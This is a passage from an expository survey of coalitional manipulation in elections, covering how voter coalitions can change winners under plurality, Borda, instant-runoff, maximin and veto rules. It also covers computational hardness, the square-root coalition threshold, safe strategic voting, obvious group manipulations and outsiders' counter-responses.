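In the running example, veto elects B, and C has 40 votes against. To elect C, its 35 supporters would need to cast 41 votes against B and 16 against A, which already has 25 from the B-voters. They can't succeed, because that requires 57 votes. A, with 60 votes against, has no chance. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy show that the candidate in last place can never benefit from manipulation under veto, since every rival would have to end up with more votes against than before, while the total number of votes stays the same.

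### Maximin

The supporters can't raise c's maximin score above N(c>w), but they can guarantee that score by all ranking c first. To elect c, they must then ensure that every other candidate gets fewer votes than c's score in at least one pairwise comparison. If w is a Condorcet winner, they must bury w below a third candidate to do this.

The third candidate may then win. In the running example, maximin elects B. Suppose all 40 A-voters try to elect A by submitting A>C>B. B still beats A by 60 to 40 but now loses to C by 75 to 25. C also beats A by 60 to 40, so the worst scores are 40 for A, 25 for B and 60 for C. C, the A-voters' last choice, wins. Sixteen A-voters submitting this ballot are enough, since C then beats B by 51 to 49.

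The C-voters would do no better. If all 35 bury B below A, A wins, and they also get their last choice.

With more candidates, the coalition may need several large defeats at once. Green-Armytage assigns each rival another candidate to beat it, then counts the votes the supporters must add to each defeat. If the defeats form a cycle, no single ballot can help with all of them. Suppose three defeats in a cycle need 20, 12 and 10 extra votes. Each ballot can add a vote to at most two of them, so the coalition needs 21 members to supply the 42 votes, even though no single defeat needs more than 20.

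### When simple instructions are enough

Some of these plans require different supporters to cast different ballots in exact proportions. Two simpler kinds of manipulation avoid this.

In a unison manipulation, all the supporters of c cast the same ballot. In a trivial manipulation, which Durand and colleagues defined in 2012, each supporter puts c first and w last and leaves the other candidates in their sincere order. Under approval and range voting, each supporter gives c the best mark and everyone else the worst. Once the supporters have agreed on c, each can fill in a trivial ballot without knowing anything about the others.

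Under plurality, approval and range voting, both methods work whenever any manipulation does. Under Coombs' rule, this is true of unison manipulation, because the supporters can all list the candidates below c in the reverse of the planned order of elimination. Trivial ballots, however, may lead to the wrong order of elimination. Under any rule that always elects a candidate ranked first by more than half the voters, both methods work if a majority prefers c to w.

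In a push-over, the coalition's members may need to cast different ballots. In the example with X, Y and Z, X still wins if all 45 Y-voters put Y first, and Z wins if they all put Z first. They have to divide their votes, which is why Durand says that unison manipulation is generally insufficient under the two-round system. A common ballot can also be insufficient under veto, because it can hurt only one rival.

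Both simple methods fail in the nine-voter Borda example. If all five supporters cast the same ballot, the candidate they rank second gets ten points from them and finishes ahead of B. If they cast trivial ballots, A drops to 7 points, but C and D each rise to 16 and B has only 15.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. Green-Armytage simulated elections under eight voting rules and checked how often the supporters could win by putting c first and w last. This worked in about 94% of the manipulable elections, both when voters and candidates had random positions on political issues and when all rankings were equally likely. In elections built from American voters' ratings of politicians, the share was 97%. Only the two-round system and instant-runoff voting fell below 90%, perhaps because of push-over.

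Trying the trivial ballots first therefore makes sense. If they elect c, the election is manipulable and the search can stop, but a more complicated plan may still work if they fail.

A successful unison manipulation also avoids the problem of fractional votes. Durand notes that if the outcome depends only on each ballot's share of the vote, unison manipulation works for the actual voters exactly when it works for the corresponding percentages.

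### Common mistakes

As under plurality, it is a mistake to count only the voters whose favourite is c. In the nine-voter Borda example, one of B's five supporters has C as a favourite. If that voter votes sincerely, B has 14 points. For B to win outright, the other four can then give A at most 5 points, C at most 2 and D at most 4. These limits total 11 points, but the four voters have 12 to give to A, C and D, so B cannot win outright.

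Another mistake is to compare c only with w. In the running example, when the 35 C-voters bury B under Borda's rule, C leads B by 95 points to 90, but the manipulation fails because A wins with 115.

The tie-breaking rule can also change the answer. The four B-voters in the nine-voter example can't make B win outright, but they can bring B level with C on 14 points, with A and D on 13 each. If ties are broken alphabetically, B wins.

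The tie-break matters even more under Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise contests. In the running example, it elects B. If 11 of the C-voters submit C>A>B, each candidate wins one contest and the tie-break decides the election. C wins if ties go to the alphabetically last candidate, but if they go to the first, A wins, which is worse for the C-voters than B winning. Durand notes that, with three candidates, Copeland's rule can coincide with either Condorcet-IRV or Black's rule depending on the tie-break, and that these two rules differ greatly in how often they are manipulable.

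Finally, showing that a coalition can't elect one challenger doesn't make the election immune to manipulation, because the coalition might still be able to elect another. Pritchard and Wilson show that checking only the runner-up is enough to find the approximate size of the smallest successful coalition when a scoring rule is used in a very large electorate and all rankings are equally likely.

Checking only whether a coalition can elect the runner-up is unsafe in general. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy studied large three-candidate elections in which every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. Under plurality, 29.17% of these elections are manipulable, but only 24.65% are manipulable in favour of the runner-up, so the shortcut would miss about 15% of the manipulable elections. In the running example under instant-runoff voting, no coalition can elect the runner-up, A,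 but a coalition can elect B, who was eliminated first.

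## How many voters are needed and how hard their ballots are to compute

A challenger's prospects come down to one number. Set aside the ballots of c's supporters, keep the outsiders' sincere ballots, and let X(c) be the smallest number of new ballots that elects c when counted together with the outsiders'. The supporters can elect c exactly when

N(c>w) ≥ X(c),

that is, when there are at least X(c) of them. The profile is coalitionally manipulable if some challenger passes this test.

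The test assumes that having more supporters than necessary does not hurt candidate c. This holds under plurality, Borda's rule, maximin and instant-runoff voting, because adding a ballot that ranks c first never makes c lose.

The running example gives the following values if no result depends on a tie-break.

| Voting rule (current winner) | Challenger c | X(c) | Supporters of c | Voters who must change their ballots |
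| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality (A) | B | 41 | 60 | 16 |
| Plurality (A) | C | 41 | 60 | 6 |
| Instant-runoff voting (C) | A | 61 | 40 | c cannot win |
| Instant-runoff voting (C) | B | 36 | 65 | 8 |
| Borda (B) | A | 61 | 40 | c cannot win |
| Borda (B) | C | 41 | 35 | c cannot win |

### Coalition size and changed ballots

X(c) includes supporters who vote sincerely, so it can be much larger than the number of voters who must change their ballots. Under plurality, C needs 41 votes to beat A but already has 35, so only six B-voters have to switch. Subtracting a candidate's first places from X(c) can give too high a number, though. Under instant-runoff voting, B needs 36 ballots and has 25 first places, a difference of 11, but eight changed ballots are enough because the other A-voters' sincere ballots pass to B once A is eliminated.

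X(c) determines whether c can win, while the number of changed ballots is the number of people an organiser would have to persuade. In *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson measure a rule's resistance to manipulation by the size of the smallest successful coalition, and also by how hard its members are to find. If the organiser knows how many voters hold each ranking but not who they are, and interviews people in random order, finding six of the 25 B-voters in the running example would take about 23 interviews on average.

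Two rules can require coalitions of the same size but differ in how many interviews it takes, on average, to find the members. In an example from Reyhani and colleagues, six voters rank C>A>B and two rank B>A>C, with ties broken at random. A wins under veto, but any two of the six C-voters can create a tie between A and C by voting against A. C wins under a scoring rule worth 3, 2 and 0 points, and A can tie only if both B-voters put A first. Finding the two voters needed takes an average of 2.6 interviews under veto and six under the scoring rule.

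The margin of victory is a different quantity again. It is the smallest number of voters who could change the winner, whether or not they would want to. In the running example under plurality it is three, because if three A-voters switched to C, C would win by 38 to 37. (Reyhani and colleagues, writing about bribery, put this number at the full gap between the top two candidates. That overlooks the fact that a voter who deserts the leader for the runner-up closes the gap by two.)

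### Which rules make the computation hard

For plurality, approval voting, range voting, veto and the two-round system, X(c) follows from the simple counts in the previous section. Schulze's rule is more complicated, but *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) proves that a computer can quickly find the ballots a coalition of any size should cast. The paper suggests that this may worry the rule's many supporters, which according to Durand include the Debian software project.

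Computing X(c) is NP-hard under instant-runoff voting, Borda's rule, maximin, ranked pairs, Baldwin's rule and Nanson's rule. A problem is NP-hard if a method that always solved it quickly could be used to quickly solve every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

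The number of manipulators needed to make their ballots hard to compute depends on the voting rule. Davies and colleagues report that it is one for instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs, and two for maximin and Borda's rule.

These results concern elections in which the number of candidates can grow without limit. If the number of candidates is fixed and all votes count equally, the computing time grows only as a power of the number of voters. For instant-runoff voting, de Panafieu and colleagues cite an exact method by Coleman and Teague whose running time is at most proportional to m!·n, where m is the number of candidates and n the number of voters. With 10,000 voters, m!·n is 60,000 for three candidates, 36 billion for ten and about 2.4 × 10²² for twenty. By this bound, the computation is always feasible for elections with three or four candidates.

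When votes carry different weights, as at a shareholders' meeting, manipulation can be hard to compute even with few candidates. The coalition has to decide which ranking each of its weighted votes will support, which resembles the NP-hard problem of splitting a set of weights into two equal piles. According to *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011), weighted manipulation is NP-hard for Borda's and Baldwin's rules with only three candidates. For Nanson's rule it is easy with three candidates and hard with four, although the rule is essentially Borda's with eliminations added.

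### Bounds and undecided elections

Bounds on X(c) are often enough to test an election. Any set of ballots that elects c gives an upper bound on X(c), and any condition that every successful set must meet gives a lower bound. If some challenger c has at least as many supporters as its upper bound, the election is manipulable. If every challenger has fewer supporters than its lower bound, the election is immune. Otherwise the verdict is "undecided".

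In the nine-voter Borda example from the previous section, the lower and upper bounds are equal. The four outsiders give A 7 points, C 8, D 9 and B none. If k supporters put B first, B gets 3k points and the three rivals share another 3k. For B to win outright, A, C and D can get at most 3k−8, 3k−9 and 3k−10 points from these supporters, or 9k−27 in all. So 9k−27 must be at least 3k, which requires k to be at least 5. The five ballots found in the previous section show that 5 is enough, so X(B) is exactly 5, the number of supporters B has.

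SVVAMP, a Python package that Durand developed for studying manipulation, works with such bounds. Its methods fall into three kinds:

- Exact methods make the two bounds equal.
- Approximate methods come with a proven limit on the difference or ratio between the bounds.
- Heuristic methods have no such guarantee, although their bounds may still be close enough to decide most elections.

For instant-runoff voting, an exact answer may require searching through elimination orders, so it helps to check first for a pairwise defeat or a super Condorcet winner. Bounds for other rules have improved over time, and in 2026 Durand used better algorithms for ranked pairs and for Baldwin's, Nanson's and Copeland's rules.

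A study of many elections should separately report those that its program could not decide. If the program proves that 300 of 1,000 elections are manipulable and 650 are immune, the manipulability rate lies between 30% and 35%. Counting the other 50 as immune would make a voting rule look safer just because its manipulations are hard to find.

### Does difficulty protect an election?

Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, trace the idea that computational difficulty can protect elections from manipulation to Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick. If voters cannot work out which insincere ballots would succeed, it may not matter that such ballots exist.

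The main objection is that NP-hardness describes the worst cases. A rule can be NP-hard to manipulate even if a computer can quickly find a manipulation in almost every election that occurs. Reyhani and colleagues add that the classification is too crude for comparing rules, because it groups together all problems solvable in polynomial time, whatever the degree of the polynomial.

Borda's rule is the clearest case. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) reviews two greedy algorithms, which make the best immediate choice at each step and are based on methods for packing bins and for sharing work among processors. Experiments with them indicate that the NP-hardness of manipulating Borda's rule gives it very little defence. SVVAMP's results for 162 American elections support this conclusion. Whenever Borda's rule or maximin was manipulable, a unison or trivial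 manipulation was enough.

Instant-runoff voting and its variants did better in the same elections, with more than three quarters of their manipulable cases needing a more elaborate plan. But the same was true of veto and the two-round system, for which a computer can easily find the plan. Plans under those two rules are elaborate because supporters must divide their votes between candidates, which is a problem of coordination more than of computation.

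For instant-runoff voting (single transferable voting with one winner), the computation also seems to get easier as the coalition grows. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) tested coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot, and found that larger coalitions took less computation to find a manipulation or prove that none exists. Requiring identical ballots rules out most push-over plans, so these experiments do not cover the hardest part of the problem.

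A more general argument starts from the coalition's size. Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that for most scoring rules and many distributions of votes, a small coalition almost never succeeds and a large one almost always does, so one can usually guess whether a coalition will succeed without computing anything. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) reports that they thought this might mean either that manipulation is easy on average or that one should look at other distributions of votes, under which it is hard.

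Only coalitions near the boundary between "small" and "large" remain in doubt. Mossel and colleagues proved that a coalition's chance of success rises smoothly across this boundary. In other areas of computer science, the hardest problems often lie where such a probability jumps abruptly, and smooth changes often accompany easy problems. Mossel and colleagues therefore take their result as a sign that manipulation is usually easy to compute. This is an argument by analogy, since their theorem concerns the chance that a manipulation exists, not the time needed to find it.

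Voters may struggle to find a profitable ballot even when a computer can find one easily. De Panafieu and colleagues cite experiments by Van der Straeten and others which suggest that the effort of working out such a ballot under instant-runoff voting can deter people from trying. This difficulty can arise with few candidates, where NP-hardness is irrelevant.

Durand rejects the premise that manipulation should be difficult, arguing that an election should end in a strong Nash equilibrium and that voters should be able to reach one easily if sincere voting is not an equilibrium. Under veto in the 25-voter example, everybody prefers z, but electing z requires 24 of the 25 voters to vote insincerely and to veto 24 different candidates. If they all vote sincerely instead, the winner is b, whom everyone ranks second to last, and only b benefits from the difficulty of the manipulation.

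Durand contrasts this with approval voting, where a poll that identifies the two leading candidates is enough for a good strategy. Under this strategy, called the leader rule, a voter approves every candidate they prefer to the leader, and also approves the leader if they prefer the leader to the runner-up. Suppose the voters in the running example begin by approving only their favourites, which puts A first and C second. If they then follow the leader rule after each poll, B, the Condorcet winner, leads after two rounds and stays in the lead.

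The argument is persuasive when manipulation leads to an equilibrium, but an easy manipulation may not lead to one. Under plurality, six B-voters can easily elect C instead of A, but C's win is no more stable than A's, since 65 voters prefer B to C and could elect B. Anyone who thinks the sincere winner is the right winner also still has a reason to value rules that are hard to manipulate.

### The square-root threshold

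The boundary between small and large coalitions lies near √n, where n is the number of voters. To see why, we can suppose voters choose their rankings independently and every ranking is equally likely, a model called impartial culture. With 10,000 voters and three candidates, each candidate gets about 3,333 first places on average, with a standard deviation of about 47.

Random departures from the average partly cancel out, so they grow only with the square root of the number of voters. Pritchard and Wilson show that the differences between candidates' scores grow at the same rate under any scoring rule, so four times as many voters make the typical winning margin only twice as large. For plurality with three candidates, their formula gives an average margin of about 49 votes with 10,000 voters and 490 with a million. A larger electorate therefore requires a larger coalition, but a smaller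 share of the voters.

*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) summarises what Xia and Conitzer proved in 2008 for cases above and below the threshold. Their theorem covers generalized scoring rules, whose outcome depends only on the signs of finitely many weighted sums of the numbers of voters with each ranking. Almost all common rules are of this kind, including instant-runoff voting and maximin. The theorem assumes that voters' rankings are drawn independently from one distribution that satisfies certain conditions.

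- **Below the threshold,** a coalition of about nᵃ voters with a < ½ succeeds with a probability of order at most nᵃ⁻⁰·⁵, which tends to 0.
- **Above it,** with a > ½, the probability of success tends to 1.

With 10,000 voters, √n is 100, n⁰·⁴ is about 40 and n⁰·⁶ is about 250. These coalition sizes are only orders of magnitude, because the convergence can be very slow. For a coalition of 40, the factor n⁻⁰·¹ is still about 0.4, so the theorem alone does not show that a coalition of that size is negligible.

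The result above the threshold applies to coalitions that are fixed in advance and whose members will vote for whichever candidate they are told to. When the members must prefer the new winner, a coalition can fail no matter how large it is. Pritchard and Wilson show that under veto with three candidates, about half of all large elections in this model are immune to such coalitions. De Panafieu and colleagues prove that under instant-runoff voting, a positive share remains immune for any number of candidates.

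Xia's own result deals with voters who must prefer the new winner. Let B be the largest number of manipulators allowed. Under impartial culture, the probability that some coalition of at most B voters can manipulate is of order

min(B/√n, 1).

"Of order" means the probability lies between two fixed multiples of this expression once n is large enough. The multiples depend on the rule and the number of candidates, but not on B or n. Each additional manipulator therefore adds 1/√n to the probability, up to a constant factor, until B reaches the order of √n. With 10,000 voters, 1/√n is one percentage point.

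Before this result, the probability for a single voter was known to be at most of order 1/√n, but the best lower bound for instant-runoff voting and most scoring rules was of order 1/n⁶⁷, which is 10⁻²⁶⁸ for 10,000 voters.

Pritchard and Wilson's formulas make it possible to put actual numbers on the probability for some rules. With three candidates and 10,000 voters they give:

| Largest coalition allowed | Plurality | Borda |
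| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 voter | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 10 voters | 14% | 8% |
| 100 voters | 89% | 66% |

Both columns fit Xia's expression, although plurality is clearly the more vulnerable of the two. This is why Durand says the result cannot be used to compare voting rules.

A coalition is less likely to be able to elect the last-placed candidate than to change the winner at all. For scoring rules other than veto, Xia finds that the probability is of order min(B/√n, 1)ᵐ⁻¹ with B manipulators, n voters and m candidates, provided B is above a certain fixed size. With ten manipulators among 10,000 voters and three candidates, this expression equals 0.01, compared with 0.1 for min(B/√n, 1) alone.

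### When the threshold does not apply

Xia's result assumes a fixed number of candidates (at least three), a large enough electorate and alphabetical tie-breaking. It covers scoring rules with whole-number points, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule, maximin and Copeland's rule. The upper bound holds for every generalized scoring rule, even if voters' rankings follow different distributions, provided that the rankings are independent and every possible ranking has at least some fixed positive probability for each voter.

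The most important assumption is that no candidate has a systematic lead. Suppose 10,000 voters choose independently, with the running example's probabilities of 40% for A>B>C, 35% for C>B>A and 25% for B>C>A. Under plurality, A's expected lead over C is 500 votes, with a standard deviation of about 86, so a coalition of 100 would almost never be enough to change the winner. With a million voters the expected lead is 50,000, so the coalition size needed grows in proportion to n, not √n.

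Xia's general theorem also covers elections whose expected result is clear. If the coalition is smaller than a certain share of the electorate, its probability of success falls exponentially as n grows. Mossel and colleagues exclude such elections by assuming that every candidate keeps a fixed positive chance of winning. The square-root threshold is therefore a guide to close elections and is unreliable when a poll shows a steady lead of several points.

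Xia also considers a model in which ballots are not independent because an adversary can alter a fixed share of them before the manipulators act. However small that share, the worst-case probability of a successful manipulation no longer shrinks as the electorate grows.

### The smallest coalition under different scoring rules

Under impartial culture, Pritchard and Wilson reduce finding the smallest coalition to a calculation that uses only the top two scores. The coalition needs to include only voters who rank the runner-up immediately above the winner. A voter who ranks the runner-up far above the winner already gives the runner-up a large advantage, so they can add less by changing their ballot.

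Under plurality, the smallest coalition that can change the winner is about as large as the winner's lead in votes. Under Borda's rule with m candidates, each member can cut the lead by m−2 points, so the coalition's size is about the lead in points divided by m−2. Under k-approval, where each voter gives one point to exactly k candidates, the coalition's size is again about equal to the lead, as long as k is at most m−2.

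The leads vary by rule. For 10,000 voters, the formulas give these average sizes for the smallest coalition. In the last column, k is half the number of candidates, rounded down.

| Candidates | Plurality | Borda | k-approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 49 | 85 | 49 |
| 4 | 37 | 47 | 42 |
| 5 | 30 | 35 | 37 |
| 6 | 26 | 29 | 34 |
| 10 | 17 | 20 | 28 |

For a given number of candidates, all three sizes are fixed multiples of the same random quantity, so a rule with a higher average is less vulnerable to coalitions of every size. Of the three rules, Borda's is the least vulnerable with three or four candidates, and k-approval is the least vulnerable with five or more.

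Under veto, if the runner-up's score is above the average of all the candidates' scores, the smallest coalition that can change the winner is about as large as the winner's lead. If the runner-up's score is below the average, no coalition can succeed. With three candidates, veto is about as vulnerable as plurality to groups of fewer than 25 voters in 10,000, and Borda's rule is safer than both. Against groups of 200 or more, veto is the safest of the three, since about half of the elections under it are immune, while elections under plurality and Borda's rule are very likely to be manipulable.

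This advantage of veto almost disappears with six candidates. Pritchard and Wilson also warn that impartial culture becomes less convincing as candidates are added, since it makes all of them about equally popular.

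## Whether the voters could know enough and act together

A challenger can have enough supporters to win and still lose because the supporters never act together. The definition of coalitional manipulability assumes that the coalition has full knowledge and coordinates perfectly, and that outsiders do not react. Slinko (2008), in *Coalitional Manipulation Under Realistic Assumptions*, lists what such coordination would require in practice. The coalition has to form, but voters can learn from an opinion poll only that they have potential partners, not who those partners are. Somebody has to work out which member should cast which ballot and tell each of them privately. The members then have to obey, although nobody has an obvious way to make them.

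### Keeping a coalition together

Where ballots are secret, nobody can check whether a member kept her promise. This matters less when the plan is credible, because no member could then gain by casting a different ballot. In the running example, the six B-voters who elect C under plurality have such a plan.

A coalition is harder to hold together when it has members to spare. Suppose ten B-voters promise to vote for C. Any one of them can go back to B without changing the result, provided the others keep their word. But if six of them reason this way, A wins. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, found a related effect in a model of plurality elections. A group of voters must unite behind one of two challengers to defeat a candidate they dislike, and each voter has only private signals of the challengers' support. The more the others vote strategically, the less reason a voter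 has to do so, and in the model's only equilibrium, voters coordinate only partly.

The 60 voters who put A last in the running example face the same choice between two challengers. *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2013) gives a four-voter example of how this can go wrong. The voters use plurality, with ties broken alphabetically, and their rankings are a>b>c, b>a>c, c>a>b and c>b>a. Candidate c wins the sincere vote with two votes. The first voter can elect b by voting for b, and the second can elect a by voting for a. If both switch, a and b still get one vote each and c still wins. Each would rather the other switched, so they have to negotiate as well as coordinate.

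Slinko and White conclude that the usual definition makes most sense when someone outside the electorate, such as a briber, directs the coalition. With the trivial ballots that Durand and colleagues defined, supporters don't need individual instructions, but they still have to agree on a challenger.

### When an unknown number of voters follow a call

Slinko and White study a less organised kind of manipulation, in which a public figure can send one message to the whole electorate but cannot give individual instructions. Only voters who share the figure's ranking might respond, and nobody knows how many will. Everyone else votes sincerely.

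In this setting, a voter has an incentive to cast an insincere ballot L if some group of voters who share her ranking, including her, would get a better winner than the sincere one by all casting L. L is unsafe if another such group would get a worse winner than the sincere one by all casting it. Otherwise, L is safe.

Slinko's slides give an example with 94 voters and Borda's rule.

| Voters | Ranking |
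| --- | --- |
| 17 | A>B>C |
| 15 | A>C>B |
| 18 | B>A>C |
| 16 | B>C>A |
| 14 | C>A>B |
| 14 | C>B>A |

B wins the sincere vote with 99 points, ahead of A with 96 and C with 87. The 17 voters who rank A>B>C can bury B by submitting A>C>B. Each voter who does so moves one point from B to C, while A stays on 96.

| Voters who switch | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 96 | 99 | 87 | B |
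| 4 | 96 | 95 | 91 | A |
| 8 | 96 | 91 | 95 | A |
| 10 | 96 | 89 | 97 | C |
| 17 | 96 | 82 | 104 | C |

If four to eight voters follow, their favourite wins, but if ten or more do, their last choice wins. Slinko and White call this overshooting. (Their formal definition has the larger and smaller groups the wrong way round, but their examples use the term in this sense.) The 15 voters with the ranking A>C>B have a safe alternative. If at least 13 of them submit C>A>B, then C, whom they prefer to B, wins with at least 100 points. If fewer than 12 do so, B wins as before.

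In some elections every strategic vote is unsafe. Slinko describes one in which a first place is worth 3 points, a second 1 and a third none. There are 30 voters with the ranking A>B>C, 20 with B>A>C and 30 with C>B>A. B wins with 120 points to A's 110 and C's 90. If between 11 and 19 of the A>B>C voters submit A>C>B instead, A wins, but if more than 20 do, C wins. The election is coalitionally manipulable, but a cautious voter who did not know how many others would join her would vote sincerely.

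Too few followers can also do harm. In *Information, interaction and manipulation in voting*, Veselova (2023) gives an example from joint work with Peters, again using Borda's rule.

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | a>b>c>e>d |
| 2 | d>c>b>e>a |
| 1 | d>c>e>a>b |
| 1 | e>d>a>c>b |

Candidate c wins with 16 points. If the first three voters all submit b>a>e>c>d, b wins with 16 points to d's 15, and these voters get their second choice instead of their third. If only one of them does so, c and d tie on 15, and a tie-break in favour of d gives all three their last choice.

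Peters and Veselova count a ballot as a manipulation only if it succeeds when everyone with the same ranking casts it, so the only remaining risk is that some of them do not cast it. On this definition, every scoring rule is safe with three candidates, and plurality, veto and k-approval are safe with any number. With five or more candidates, Borda's rule is unsafe for some numbers of voters.

Compromising under plurality is also safe by Slinko and White's definition. In the running example, B-voters who switch to C either elect C or leave A in place. Slinko and White give the 2000 US presidential election as a real example. Voters who preferred Ralph Nader to Al Gore and Gore to George W. Bush could safely have voted for Gore. In Florida, which decided the election, Bush finished 537 votes ahead of Gore, while 97,488 people voted for Nader. So a safe manipulation may not happen even when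 only a small share of the voters concerned would have to take part.

Slinko and White proved that if a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and is not dictatorial, there is a profile in which a single voter can gain by casting a safe insincere ballot. This strengthens the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but like that theorem it guarantees only one such profile. Calling a ballot safe also assumes that voters with the same ranking who vote strategically all cast that ballot, and that everyone else votes sincerely. Two voters with the same ranking might have two safe ballots to choose from, and succeed if they choose the same one but elect their last choice if they choose differently. Voters with other rankings might also vote insincerely. Slinko and White infer that where voters can hardly communicate, many incentives to vote strategically are weak. They leave open how far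 social networks have changed this.

### Coalitions that know only poll results

Veselova tested whether voters who know less manipulate less, using coalitions whose members have the same ranking, all cast the same insincere ballot and know only what a poll has published. The poll might publish the whole profile, the candidates' scores, their order, or just the winner. A coalition has an incentive to manipulate if the insincere ballot does at least as well as the sincere one in every profile consistent with the poll and the members' own ranking, and better in at least one.

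Veselova computed how often some coalition has such an incentive with three candidates and 3 to 15 voters, when all rankings are equally likely. Under plurality, the two-round system and instant-runoff voting, publishing less information never reduced the frequency and often raised it. The same was true, with few exceptions, of Borda's and Copeland's rules. When the published poll results showed only the winner, the frequency approached 1 under all these rules as the number of voters grew. Veselova also proved this limit for plurality and Borda's rule with any number of candidates.

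This happens because a voter who ranks the winner last has nothing to lose. Suppose the voters in the running example know only that A has won under plurality. The 25 B-voters cannot make things worse by voting for C, and the 35 C-voters cannot make things worse by voting for B, so both groups have an incentive to manipulate. If both act on it, B gets 35 votes, C gets 25, and A wins again with 40. Voters with full knowledge could rule out many hopeless attempts that are worth trying when they know only the winner.

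These figures therefore measure how often voters would be willing to try, not how often they would succeed. In this model, ignorance makes strategic voting more common but less accurate. An election that A wins by a landslide can count as manipulable because the voters do not know about the landslide.

Veto is the exception. A voter with the ranking a>b>c already votes against c, so her only way to help a defeat b is to vote against b instead. This removes a vote against c, her last choice, and c becomes more likely to win as more voters do the same. Veselova found that veto is almost immune to such coalitions when there are more than ten voters and information is incomplete.

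### Manipulations that need no knowledge of the other ballots

Some coalitions don't need a poll to manipulate an election. In November 2026, Arribillaga and colleagues published a definition of manipulation for a coalition whose members know one another's preferences and can commit to a joint plan, but know nothing about how anyone else will vote. Troyan and Morrill had introduced the underlying notion for individuals, and this definition extends it to groups.

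For any set of ballots the coalition might submit, list every candidate who could still win, depending on the other ballots. Let T be the list for the members' truthful ballots and F the list for some false ones. The false ballots are an obvious group manipulation if at least one of these conditions holds:

- some candidate in T is worse, in every member's opinion, than every candidate in F; or
- some candidate in F is better, in every member's opinion, than every candidate in T.

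In the first case, lying rules out a bad result that could occur if the coalition voted honestly, and in the second, it allows a good result that otherwise could not occur. When there are at least three candidates, a coalition can tell from the two lists alone that a lie is useful exactly when the lie fits one of these cases.

The 60 voters who put A last in the running example have an obvious group manipulation under plurality. If they vote truthfully, 25 for B and 35 for C, any of the three candidates can win, depending on the other 40 voters. If all 60 vote for B, only B can win, which rules out A, the candidate they all rank last. The six B-voters who can elect C have no such manipulation, because the other 94 voters can elect any candidate no matter how the six vote. Their plan depends on knowing that the race between A and C is close.

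Arribillaga and colleagues first consider rules that depend only on voters' favourites, such as plurality. If such a rule has at least three possible winners, it is free of obvious group manipulations only if it is a dictatorship. To be free of them, the rule must ensure that a coalition able to make a candidate's victory impossible does so whenever none of its members ranks that candidate first. Plurality fails this test in the example above, where the 60 voters exclude A by uniting behind B but not by splitting their votes between B and C.

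The second result covers every rule that elects any candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, including plurality, instant-runoff voting and all Condorcet rules. With three or more voters and three or more candidates, every such rule has an obvious group manipulation, except possibly when there are exactly four voters and three candidates.

The proof uses a majority cycle. The voters are divided into three groups, each smaller than half the electorate, with the rankings a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b. Any other candidates are ranked below these three. If a wins, the second and third groups, which together form a majority, both prefer c to a. When they vote truthfully, a can win, but if they all rank c first, c is certain to win. The same reasoning applies if b or c wins, and if anyone else wins, all the voters prefer a to the winner.

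Four voters cannot form three groups that each contain fewer than half the voters. With four candidates, a four-way cycle replaces the three groups, but with three candidates some rules are exceptions. These include every scoring rule that gives 1 point for first place, t for second and 0 for third, with t at least ½ and less than ⅔. Borda's rule is the case t = ½.

Except in that case, the smallest coalition with an obvious manipulation contains about half the electorate. Under any rule that respects majorities, coalitions of fewer than half the voters have no obvious manipulation. If the number of voters n is odd, the smallest coalition that has one contains (n+1)/2 voters. If n is even, it contains n/2 or n/2+1. Under plurality it contains n/2, or 50 voters in an electorate of 100. Since this size is nearly the same for all these rules, it doesn't help in choosing between them.

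A rule can avoid obvious manipulations by smaller groups without being any better for voters. Suppose one designated voter decides the election unless all the others agree on a different candidate. With 100 voters, no coalition of 98 or fewer has an obvious manipulation. Parity voting between two candidates also avoids obvious manipulations by smaller groups when the number of voters is odd, but only because any voter outside the coalition can reverse the result, so the members can't predict what their ballots will do.

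Small coalitions in close elections therefore must know the other ballots, but majorities need this knowledge much less. A majority still has to agree on a challenger, and Arribillaga and colleagues assume that it does.

### When outsiders respond

In real elections, outsiders may hear of a plan and respond with their own. According to Slinko and White, Pattanaik (1976), in *Counter-threats and strategic manipulation under voting schemes*, and Barberà, in a 1980 paper, examined how groups could respond when an individual threatens to manipulate. Slinko and White also say that a voter who expects an unfavourable response may decide to vote sincerely. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Games for k-Approval Voting Rules* (2017) uses "countermanipulators" for voters who cannot manipulate an election themselves but can stop others from doing so.

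In the running example, counter-threats do not protect A under plurality. If six B-voters switch to C, C wins, and the 40 A-voters get their last choice. They can respond by moving 23 of their votes to B, who then beats C by 42 to 41. But B is the favourite of those six voters, so the threat would encourage them. If 16 C-voters switch to B instead, B wins, and the A-voters have no useful response because the only other candidate they could help is C, their last choice.

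Other voters can respond more effectively when the challenger lacks majority support. The earlier electorate had 49 R>L>F voters, 24 L>R>F, 24 L>F>R and 3 F>L>R. Borda's rule elects L, but the 49 can elect R by ranking L last. If the other 51 voters all respond with L>F>R, L wins with 102 points to F's 100 and R's 98. An incomplete response can elect F instead. If the three F-voters stay sincere while the other 48 submit L>F>R, F wins with 103 points, the worst result for 73 of the 100 voters.

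The earlier pairwise check helps predict whether outsiders can respond. If a majority prefers w to c, the outsiders are that majority, and under any rule that meets the informed majority coalition criterion, they can restore w once they know the coalition's ballots. If a majority prefers c to w, the outsiders are a minority. Under plurality, instant-runoff voting or a Condorcet rule, they can do nothing against a majority that ranks c first. Under Borda's rule, they might still succeed if they voted last.

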